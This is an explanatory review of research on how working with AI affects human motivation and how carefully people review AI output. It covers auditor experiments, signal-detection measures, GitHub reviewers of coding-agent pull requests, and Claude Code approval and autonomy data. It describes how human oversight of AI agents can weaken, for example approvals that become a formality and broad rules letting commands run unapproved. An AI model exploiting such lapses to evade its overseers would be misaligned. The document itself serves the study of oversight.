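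When people went from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to *Research*, an article on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website. Both stayed about the same in people who worked without AI throughout, so the tedium of a second task alone doesn't explain the change. These figures are percentage changes in questionnaire scores, and we can't compare them with the 0.07 standard deviations in the slogan experiment without knowing how much the scores varied.

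Motivation fell on the next task, which people did without AI. Nobody in these experiments had to approve an AI's work or look for its mistakes. The results apply most directly to someone who drafts reports with ChatGPT in the morning and audits AI outputs unaided in the afternoon. That person might begin the audit more bored than a colleague who had written the reports without AI. The results apply less directly to an annotator who compares answers all day, because that person never switches from working with AI to working without it.

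The results also fit poorly with self-determination theory. According to that theory, people are more motivated when their need for autonomy is met. Participants felt more in control when they went back to working alone after working with AI, but their motivation fell.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a sense of control is only part of autonomy, and that the need for competence may have suffered, since participants produced better work with AI and lost that advantage when they worked alone. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest instead that AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating ones, and that people feel the contrast when they return to solo work. But solo work gives the demanding parts back, so by this account it should be more interesting than the work with AI. A simpler explanation may be that once people have had an easy way of doing something, the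 hard way feels like a chore. This explanation doesn't rely on psychological needs, and researchers could test it by giving people a helpful human partner for the first task and then taking the partner away.

### Why do many studies find the opposite?

Many studies, most of them in education, link AI to higher motivation. Among the examples described in the meta-analysis *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (2026), Iranian students of English who had lessons with ChatGPT ended up more motivated than a comparison group and wrote more accurately. Another study it describes suggests that when programming students have help from a language model, their basic psychological needs may be better met and they may become more autonomously motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, a study of university students, also cites reviews and experiments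 that mostly report gains in motivation.

Students in these studies usually write an essay themselves and the AI helps or comments on it, so the essay remains their own and they find out how to improve. A reviewer instead comments on what the AI has written and may never find out whether the comments were right. Many of the studies also compare AI with conventional teaching, and a new tool may be more engaging than that without being very good.

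Novelty could explain some of the benefit. In an experiment with 444 professionals, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of them access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access reported higher job satisfaction, but the difference had disappeared two weeks later. Novelty probably doesn't explain everything, because the meta-analysis cites language courses of eight to twelve weeks in which students' motivation rose.

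*Validating the AIM–N*, which tests a questionnaire on AI and motivation in higher education, reports some less favourable evidence from students. Those who used AI more were more likely to see their assignments as pointless and to work because of deadlines and pressure, but they were no less likely to value learning. They may have used AI to get rid of what they saw as busywork, in which case seeing the assignments as pointless led them to use AI, rather than the reverse.

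Surveys of employees are also mixed. In *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, collaborating with AI was associated with more engagement at work, apparently because employees found their work more meaningful and felt more confident in their creativity. Nikolova and colleagues cite a study by Bryson and colleagues in which people in Finland who used AI more intensively were slightly more engaged but no more satisfied with their jobs.

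*Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) found a small negative relationship between AI use and later intrinsic motivation. Wang and Li surveyed 313 Chinese employees who used AI at work, then surveyed them again a month later. Employees whose initial AI use was one standard deviation higher had intrinsic motivation about 0.11 standard deviations lower a month later, after adjustment for their earlier motivation, burnout, age and income. Without the adjustments, the correlation was weak (−0.07) and could easily have been chance. Heavier users were also more likely to feel ineffective at work a month later, and this association was stronger (0.30). That would fit a loss of competence, but Wang and Li did not measure whether people's needs were met, and burnt-out employees may also turn to AI to save effort.

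Surveys like these ask how much people use AI but rarely what they do with it. One employee might have AI draft letters while another spends the day approving letters that AI drafted, and both could accurately report working with AI most of the time. If AI makes work more enjoyable for the first and less enjoyable for the second, the average might show no effect.

Several researchers think the effect on motivation depends mainly on who makes the decisions. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* predicts that people will lose intrinsic motivation if they let AI make the core decisions in a task, but not if they hand over parts of the task while staying in charge. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites evidence that people find work more meaningful when they deal with the AI directly, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome, though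 at least some of that evidence comes from imagined jobs. People who approve AI work in real jobs are often accountable for the outcome but have little say in the decision, which could be worse than having neither accountability nor a say.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. The students in the classroom who had the least say over their stories were the least satisfied, and the students in the factory experiment who obeyed the AI saw less value in their work than those who could overrule it. Only the results from Wu, Liu and colleagues clearly point the other way, since their participants lost interest when they regained control.

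Feedback could also explain much of the pattern. The students who gain motivation from AI tend to have a say in their work and frequent feedback, whereas a typical approver has little of either. An employer could separate the effects of the two by letting some annotators help write the rating guidelines, telling others each week which of their ratings were wrong, doing both for a third group, and doing neither for a fourth. If a say in the guidelines made no difference without the weekly results, giving annotators more control would be a poor use of money.

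## Do less motivated people check less well?

Approving AI output may lower reviewers' motivation, but that puts nobody at risk unless less motivated reviewers also miss more errors.

In *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford combined 183 samples covering 212,468 people in education, work and physical activities. Those with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.45. If you picked two people at random, the more motivated one would do better about 57 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.21 and about 65 per cent with 0.45, compared with 50 per cent if motivation made no difference. So motivation helps to predict performance, but many less motivated people still do better than more motivated ones.

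Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. This matters for checking because an employer can count reviews much more easily than judge their quality. If this pattern holds for annotators, a bonus for each rating would mostly produce more ratings, and the number of false claims annotators catch would depend more on their interest in the work than on the bonus.

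Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when incentives depended directly on performance. Paying reviewers for good checking might therefore make their intrinsic motivation less important, but the employer would need to know which outputs were faulty, and that is usually what the reviewers are there to find out.

These correlations can't show that motivation causes good work. Good work may also cause motivation, as self-determination theory predicts. Auditors may come to like auditing because they are good at finding errors, and a boring auditing job might attract people who were never good at it. The averages also cover many kinds of activity, and looking for rare errors may differ from most of them, since even motivated people find it hard to stay alert for long. Better evidence would come from experiments that change people's motivation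 and then measure how well they check.

### Telling workers what the work is for

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers looked for cells in medical images and clicked as close as possible to the centre of each one. Every image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid ten cents, and the rate then fell a cent at a time to two cents. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and they did not know that they were in an experiment.

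The researchers thanked one randomly chosen group and told them their work would help cancer researchers identify tumour cells. They gave a second group no reason for the work and called the cells "objects of interest". They gave a third group no reason either, and warned them that their work would not be kept.

| | Purpose explained | No reason given | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
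| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average rating of the task's meaning (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Explaining the purpose got people to do more work, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Discarding the work had the opposite effect. Workers in that group labelled about as many images as those who got no reason, but their accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. (That figure counts every image equally, so prolific workers influence it more than they influence the averages in the table.)

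The loss of accuracy among workers whose labels would be thrown away probably had more to do with the lack of consequences than with a lack of meaning. Chandler and Kapelner point out that people who know nobody will check their work have no incentive to do it carefully. The workers whose labels would be thrown away also did not find the task significantly less meaningful than the workers who were given no reason for it. However, only people who stayed to the end rated the task, so the ratings may leave out the most discouraged.

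The group that knew the purpose is a better test of motivation. These workers found the task more meaningful and did more work, but the work was no better, which is the reverse of the pattern in the meta-analysis. Perhaps the explanation made them value the result without making the clicking any more interesting. Among Americans, it raised ratings of meaning by 1.3 points but ratings of enjoyment by only 0.3. This interpretation would reconcile the experiment with the meta-analysis, which concerned intrinsic motivation, but it would not support the argument that a reviewer who is bored but believes in the work will check it well.

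The experiment may also have missed a real improvement. Some people stayed only because of the explanation, and they may have been less careful than the rest. The easier measure also left little room for improvement, because workers already clicked within five pixels of about 91 per cent of the cells. On the stricter measure, American workers who knew the purpose were 3.9 points more accurate, which was borderline statistically significant, while Indian workers showed no gain.

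Finding 90 cells in every picture is also quite different from finding one bad command among a hundred good ones. The quality measure counted the cells that workers found and ignored clicks in the wrong places, so it resembles a catch rate without a false alarm rate. Still, a company that tells its annotators what their ratings are for is probably more likely to get more ratings than better ones. It should worry more if reviewers start to believe that nobody uses their comments, as some of the statistics tutors suspected.

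### Reminding auditors why they like the job

Financial auditors do something closer to reviewing AI output. A company's managers produce a figure, such as the value of a business they have bought, and the auditor decides whether to accept it. Kadous and Zhou (2019), in *How Does Intrinsic Motivation Improve Auditor Judgment in Complex Audit Tasks?*, tested whether auditors do this better after a reminder of what they like about their work. For the reminder, auditors ranked a list of reasons for liking their job, all to do with the work itself. The researchers used the ranking only to get the auditors to think about these reasons.

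Auditors who did the exercise took in a broader range of information than the others, thought about it more deeply and asked for more relevant extra evidence. They were also better at recognising a biased estimate, and the researchers' analysis suggests this was because they used the evidence better. This is some of the most direct evidence that motivation helps people find errors in other people's work.

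But the exercise may have improved auditors' work by getting them to think about auditing, whether or not it raised their motivation. When Zhou (2018) reused the exercise in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, the comparison group ranked reasons for eating at a restaurant, which wouldn't have turned their minds to auditing. Zhou explains that researchers who use such prompts often don't check whether motivation rose, because people may not notice the effect on themselves. A third group that ranked the steps of a good audit would help to show whether motivation made the difference.

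The exercise reminds people of an interest they already have, so it presumably works best on auditors who like something about their job. A reviewer who has spent six months approving file listings may have trouble ranking reasons to like the work.

Zhou asked 149 auditors, with about four years' experience on average, to judge whether a company's forecast of its revenue growth was reasonable, and first gave some of them the exercise. Before making the judgment, some of the 149 read that their firm was worried about costly investigations of explanations other than the client's, and the others read that it was worried about auditors accepting the client's explanations uncritically. They could then open up to 14 pieces of evidence, whose titles made clear that six supported the forecast, six counted against it and two were neutral.

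Auditors who had not done the exercise found the forecast more reasonable if they had read that their firm was worried about costs than if they had read that it was worried about uncritical acceptance. Among auditors who had done the exercise, the firm's worry made no significant difference to their judgement, but those who had read about costs spent more of their attention on evidence against the forecast.

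The exercise did not make auditors read more. On average, they opened about seven items and spent five and a half minutes on them, with no significant difference between the groups, so a manager who monitored reading time would have seen no effect.

The result is fragile, however. The main effect was borderline significant (p = 0.05) when Zhou excluded nine auditors who had misdescribed or disputed their firm's concern, and not significant when they were included (p = 0.18). The forecast was also deliberately ambiguous, so nobody could say which auditors had judged it correctly. In a later version, *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, Zhou again concludes that the exercise leads auditors to consider more evidence against the answer their incentives favour.

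That isn't always an improvement. The auditors who skipped the exercise read a fairly even mix of evidence whatever their firm wanted, which Zhou had not expected. Those who did it favoured evidence that went against their firm's concern, so when the firm wanted more scepticism, they gave relatively less attention to unfavourable evidence. The same tendency that helps a reviewer resist pressure to clear the queue could also lead them to resist a request to be careful.

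Zhou also told another group in advance that they would have to justify their conclusion in writing and that the researchers would evaluate their reasoning against auditing standards. These auditors still found the forecast more reasonable when their firm was worried about costs, presumably because they could find a respectable justification for either answer. The image labellers, by contrast, became careless when they knew that nobody would use their work.

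Harder thinking can even make checking worse. In *The Effects of Future Identity and Utility Value*, Hickey encouraged auditors to picture a future career inside or outside auditing, and emphasised that the task would be useful either for audit careers or more broadly. Those who pictured a career elsewhere and heard about the broader benefits thought more about the evidence but used it to support the client's claims, and they did worse than auditors whose thinking challenged those claims. Motivation to do the task isn't enough if the reviewer doesn't want to find errors. For example, a programmer who is enthusiastic about a coding agent might study its work closely and mostly find reasons to approve it.

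### An experiment in which AI does the first audit

None of these experiments used AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two that would, each with about 120 auditors. They build partly on the work of Kadous and Zhou, and on *It Goes Without Saying*, in which Kadous, Proell, Rich and Zhou found that intrinsically motivated auditors were more willing to raise serious problems with colleagues. This willingness matters too, because an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't report does as much harm as one the reviewer misses.

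In the first experiment, junior auditors would examine a bank's estimate of how much it will lose on bad loans. Half would work through the steps themselves. The others would watch a tool like ChatGPT do most of the work and then record the outcome. Both groups would spend the same amount of time on the task, then answer questions about autonomy, competence and relatedness, and about why they would put effort into the task again. Holmstrom and Peters predict that the auditors who used AI will report less autonomous motivation.

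The second experiment would give the same task to more senior auditors, again with or without AI. Half of each group would rank reasons for liking their work, as in the earlier studies, while the rest ranked something irrelevant. Finally, everyone would judge another client's estimate without using AI. The researchers would plant problems in it, some obvious and others visible only to an auditor who connected several pieces of information. The software would record how long people spent on each piece.

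The ranking exercise tests whether motivation explains any harm that AI does. Suppose auditors find six of ten planted problems after working by hand and four after using AI. If the exercise raises the AI group to six and doesn't change the other group's score, lost motivation is a plausible explanation. If it raises both groups by one, motivation helps people check, but AI probably caused the harm in some other way.

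Even the predicted result would leave some doubt about whether motivation was the cause. Watching a tool work might make auditors drowsy, and any exercise that got them thinking again would then help them more than it helped the other auditors. In the second experiment, the researchers would also measure motivation only after the auditors had made their judgements, so auditors who felt they had done badly might report less motivation.

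The second experiment would also be small, with 30 auditors in each of its four groups. If AI worsened judgement by half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect, so employers could learn little from a null result.

Holmstrom and Peters do not appear to have published any results. The selected publications on Peters's UW–Madison profile run to 2026 and do not include the study.

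Any results will apply only indirectly to people who review AI output. The auditors who use AI in the first task don't have to look for its mistakes, and in the second task they check figures from a company's management. But the design has an advantage over asking people to check an AI's work, because they might then look less closely for reasons unrelated to motivation. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found evidence that auditors treat cues from automated tools as a substitute for seeking information themselves, which even a motivated auditor could do. Holmstrom and Peters avoid confusing this kind of overreliance with lost motivation by measuring performance on a later task without AI.

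### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured needs, motivation and catch rate in the same reviewers over several weeks. An employer with a few hundred reviewers could do it. Each week, the employer would give reviewers a short questionnaire about their needs and their reasons for checking, mix known errors into their normal work, and record their catch and false alarm rates. If lost motivation causes careless checking, motivation should usually fall before catch rates do. If catch rates fall first, reviewers may be losing interest because they can tell they are doing badly.

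The employer would also have to change some reviewers' motivation at random, and the obvious ways to do this have side effects. Telling reviewers which errors they missed might make them feel more competent, but it would also teach them what errors look like, so they could catch more without being more motivated. A cleaner method would be to let half the reviewers choose between two equally familiar kinds of output and assign the same mix to the others, which should increase the first group's autonomy without teaching either group anything.

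The groups would need to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run will catch anywhere from 10 to 18 out of 20 in most weeks, just by luck, so one person's bad week means very little. With 100 reviewers in each group, luck would shift a group's weekly average by only about one percentage point. If motivation then fell for two months while catch rates held steady, employers would still have a good reason to make the job less dreary, but they shouldn't expect that to catch more errors.

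## Do reviewers look less closely over time, and how can one tell?

Some researchers have followed reviewers of AI output for months, but without measuring their motivation. They have mostly counted things that are easy to record, such as approvals and comments, which can change for reasons unrelated to how carefully reviewers check.

An employer who knew which outputs were faulty could measure scrutiny directly, using the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. One reads carefully, catches 18 of the faulty outputs and flags 1 per cent of the 980 sound ones. The other reads nothing and flags 3 per cent of the outputs at random.

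| | Careful auditor | Auditor who flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught | 18 | 0.6 on average |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97% |

The careful auditor misses two faulty outputs and the other misses about 19, yet a manager couldn't tell the two auditors apart by their approval rates. When faults are rare, nearly all the outputs a reviewer checks are sound, so the approval rate depends very little on how the reviewer handles the faulty ones.

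*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out ways to test how well people use AI, combines the two rates using signal detection theory. This theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise an alarm. Its measure of how well they can tell them apart is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 1 per cent becomes −2.33. The careful auditor scores 1.28 − (−2.33) = 3.61. The other auditor scores 0, as would anyone who flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate.

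The measure d′ helps show why an auditor has started to approve more outputs. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent and the false alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.17 per cent, d′ is still about 3.6. The auditor can tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but wants stronger evidence before flagging an output. If the catch rate falls to 75 per cent and the false alarm rate stays at 1 per cent, d′ drops to 3.0, and the auditor has become worse at finding faults.

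Reviewers can sensibly want stronger evidence before flagging an output when faults are rarer. In the example, there are 49 sound outputs for every faulty one. If misses and false alarms matter equally, the auditor should flag an output only when its suspicious features are at least 49 times as likely in a faulty output as in a sound one. If the AI improves until only ten outputs in 1,000 are faulty, that figure rises to 99. Good reviewers should therefore approve more outputs as an AI improves, unless a miss is so harmful that they should flag anything doubtful.

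### What time, comments and overrides miss

Most employers don't know which outputs are faulty, so they can't measure what share of faults reviewers catch and use indirect measures instead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether human approval is real by looking at evidence such as how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

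The time before approval includes time when nobody is reading. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments finished their notes 3.4 hours earlier when an AI system had drafted them. But among the 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the time spent actively editing was about the same. A hospital that used completion time to judge how carefully staff checked their notes would have wrongly concluded that they were rushing. Even reading time can mislead. It would have missed the change in Zhou's auditors, who chose different evidence but spent about as long on it.

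A reviewer's comments may not show how closely they read the code. A careful reader may have nothing to add if the code is sound, and someone who only glances at the first line can still complain about its formatting.

An override or edit doesn't always mean that the reviewer caught an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which examined drafts and final versions of 200 notes, found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details about a patient's circumstances, such as transport problems. Those details may have been correct but distracting. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

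*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. That inference is reasonable over 1,000 outputs but not over 20, because if 2 per cent of outputs are faulty, a batch of 20 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no faults. The comparison also misses the auditor who flags at random, because a total of about 30 overrides looks plausible for a machine that made 20 mistakes.

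Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, false alarms matter too, because a doctor who overrides an AI's correct diagnosis can hurt a patient. But harm is even harder to measure than errors, especially when it is rare.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used public review records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

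Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent of reviews, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves, approvals rose only from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest did not change.

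The approval rate can rise without reviewers accepting more pull requests, because a pull request on GitHub can receive several reviews, and each can approve it, request changes or just comment. Someone who comments on each pull request one day and approves it the next has an approval rate of 50 per cent, which rises to 100 per cent if they start approving straight away. Reviewers requested changes in only 11.2 per cent of reviews at the start, and this fell to 5.6 per cent. The share of reviews that just commented must therefore have fallen from about 61 to 52 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the rise in approvals.

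Reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue and then received less active inspection. The records can't confirm this because they don't show when a reviewer started reading.

General leniency is a poor explanation for the rise in approvals of agents' work, because it would have raised approvals of people's work too, and those fell. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8 per cent for people's work and 30.7 per cent for agents' work. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agents' work.

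The comparison can't show whether the agents deserved the extra approvals. It also compares two groups of reviewers who only partly overlap, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually. The human-written code may have changed as well. If programmers gave agents the routine jobs and kept the difficult ones, reviewers would approve less human code without becoming stricter.

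Yu and colleagues also found that among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. They take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one agent's code. The evidence is weak because it rests on 75 reviewer-agent pairs, almost none of which let one person's reviews of two agents be compared directly. All the agents also received updates during 2025, so they may have improved together. When the researchers included people who had reviewed only one agent, the rise was clear only for Copilot.

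In a separate analysis, approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date. This does not rule out better agents as the cause, because experience and date are hard to separate. Everyone's later reviews have later dates, and half of these people did 17 reviews or fewer. Experience could also improve the code itself, since a programmer who has reviewed twenty of an agent's pull requests may have learned which jobs to give it and how to describe them.

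The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but a change of 200 lines can contain five bugs or none. Later data show signs of improvement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33 per cent in October 2025 to 19 per cent in April 2026. Part of that fall may reflect people using the tool for other things, such as writing documents and analysing data.

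### Do fewer comments mean less inspection?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results: reviewers had learned to trust the agents, they had too much work, or they had fallen into a habit of approving. They favour habit, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

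But reviewers will also comment less if the code gets better, even if they inspect it just as closely. The number of comments depends on how many problems the code has, what share of them the reviewer finds, and what share of those the reviewer mentions. Suppose a typical pull request has two problems, and the reviewer finds half of them and mentions everything they find, which makes one comment per review. If the number falls to 0.79, the reviewer may be finding only about 40 per cent of the problems, or may still be finding half of them in code that has about 1.6 problems per pull request. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer requests for changes, and the records show both.

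The researchers also point out that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before. Some of this link between approvals and comments comes from how GitHub labels reviews. A comment-only review lowers the approval rate and usually adds to the comment count, so anyone who submits fewer of these reviews will seem both more approving and less thorough.

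A follow-up study of the same 400 reviewers makes the habit explanation look weaker. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers lost care, but found little change in the wording of 10,104 comments. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of each reviewer's comments and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers referred to specific files and functions about as often as before, and the share of comments that asked a question, suggested an action or included code only fell from about 73 to 71 per cent.

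The reviewers who still commented had probably read at least some of the code, because it is hard to write a specific comment without doing so. But they may have read less of it than before, and others may have approved pull requests without reading them at all, leaving no comments to analyse.

Yu, Liu and Zhang also found that changes in the approval rate tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so wording did not give the early warning of careless approval they had hoped for. A language model detected differences between individual reviewers' earlier and later comments, but the direction of these differences varied from person to person. Someone who reviews login code in February and payment code in June would show such a change without being any less careful.

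Neither study shows how many faults reviewers missed. Researchers could find out by giving experts a random mix of early and late pull requests, without the dates or the original reviews, and asking them to list the faults. If reviewers had flagged 60 per cent of the listed faults in their early reviews and 40 per cent of equally serious ones in their late reviews, they would have become less careful or less able. If they had flagged 60 per cent both times, the extra approvals would suggest that the agents' work had improved.

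### Busy but not checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied careless oversight by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it. Participants described writing short prompts, skimming summaries, approving commands unread and watching YouTube while the agent worked. But no single behaviour reliably distinguished good oversight from bad. A short prompt could come from someone who wasn't paying attention or from someone who knew exactly what to ask for. A long conversation could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had gone wrong.

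Some interviewees knew when they were neglecting to check. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who found that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how carefully they review.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 such faults with results, or 39 per cent.

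In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look over its work. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't see what it meant. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds. A participant could sensibly test it with a cancelled charge and find nothing wrong. To expose the fault, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

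Participants' confidence did not help identify who had missed a fault. In 34 of 43 cases where a fault was missed, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart rate did not distinguish caught faults from missed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

Time looked more useful, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the faults they had found, so requiring everyone to take ten minutes might catch few additional errors. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who monitored keystrokes might wrongly conclude that they were idle.

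People's ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one hidden fault and missed another rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the fault. Asking an auditor every week how thoroughly they checked might therefore reveal a decline in that auditor's work, but it would be a poor way to compare two auditors.

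The participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three, so they did not become less careful over time. But between these two sets of tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed, a warning most reviewers don't get. One participant said this feedback made them suspect a trap.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

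### What AI companies see their users do

The paid testers whom Anthropic showed a dangerous command provide more direct evidence of a decline. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all prompts, which suggests that testers late in a session hardly distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, although the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Some of the difference may be between people rather than over time, because testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The result also covers only a single session, so it can't show what happens over months.

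Many users avoid prompts by writing rules that let some commands run without approval. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as one allowing every command that starts Python. A Python program can do almost anything. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that a "sizable minority" of the people in its internal traffic also allow every command that begins with "python".

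These rules make approval rates even harder to interpret. A user who exempts routine commands sees prompts only for unusual ones and may well refuse a larger share of them, even though they examine far fewer of the agent's actions than before.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, a share that rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

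This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from the number of interruptions. Users have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And many interruptions aren't about catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections 32 per cent of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17 per cent.

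The figures may also reflect differences between users. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Fewer interventions don't always mean worse supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better test of whether experienced users are still watching would be to find sessions in which the agent made a serious mistake and compare how often new and experienced users stopped it in time.

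## What besides lost motivation could make scrutiny fall?

Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands late in a session than early on. They may have lost motivation, but they may also have been tired, or have learned that nearly every prompt was harmless. An employer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A reviewer may no longer understand the code, which a coffee break won't fix, or may have too many reports to read in the time available, in which case a bonus won't help.

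### Watching for too long

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular jumps and report the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over a two-hour watch, people noticed far fewer double jumps by the end of the first half-hour, and the decline then continued more slowly. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

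Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. The effect of feedback would also fit a loss of motivation, since feedback can make people feel competent.

It is less clear what declines. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Over time they reported fewer of the larger disks but also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) did not change. They could apparently still tell the disks apart, but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a larger one. But people who look away or daydream also make fewer reports, both correct and false, so lapses of attention are hard to distinguish from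 caution. Hemmerich and colleagues find that recent studies support both of these explanations more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

The vigilance decrement has three main explanations. According to depletion theories, attention is a limited supply that runs down and needs rest. According to under-stimulation theories, monotony lets the mind drift. In the opportunity-cost theory of Kurzban and colleagues, people turn to other thoughts because these seem more worthwhile than the task, not because anything has run out. If this theory is right, the decrement is itself a loss of motivation, though one that takes minutes rather than months.

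Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, used money to test these ideas. Participants watched photographs that faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key when they saw a city and not press it when they saw a mountain. One picture in ten was a mountain. In one version, they started with $18 and lost 25 cents for each mistake on a mountain. In the other, a mistake on a single marked mountain would cost them the whole $18, and they did not know when that mountain would appear.

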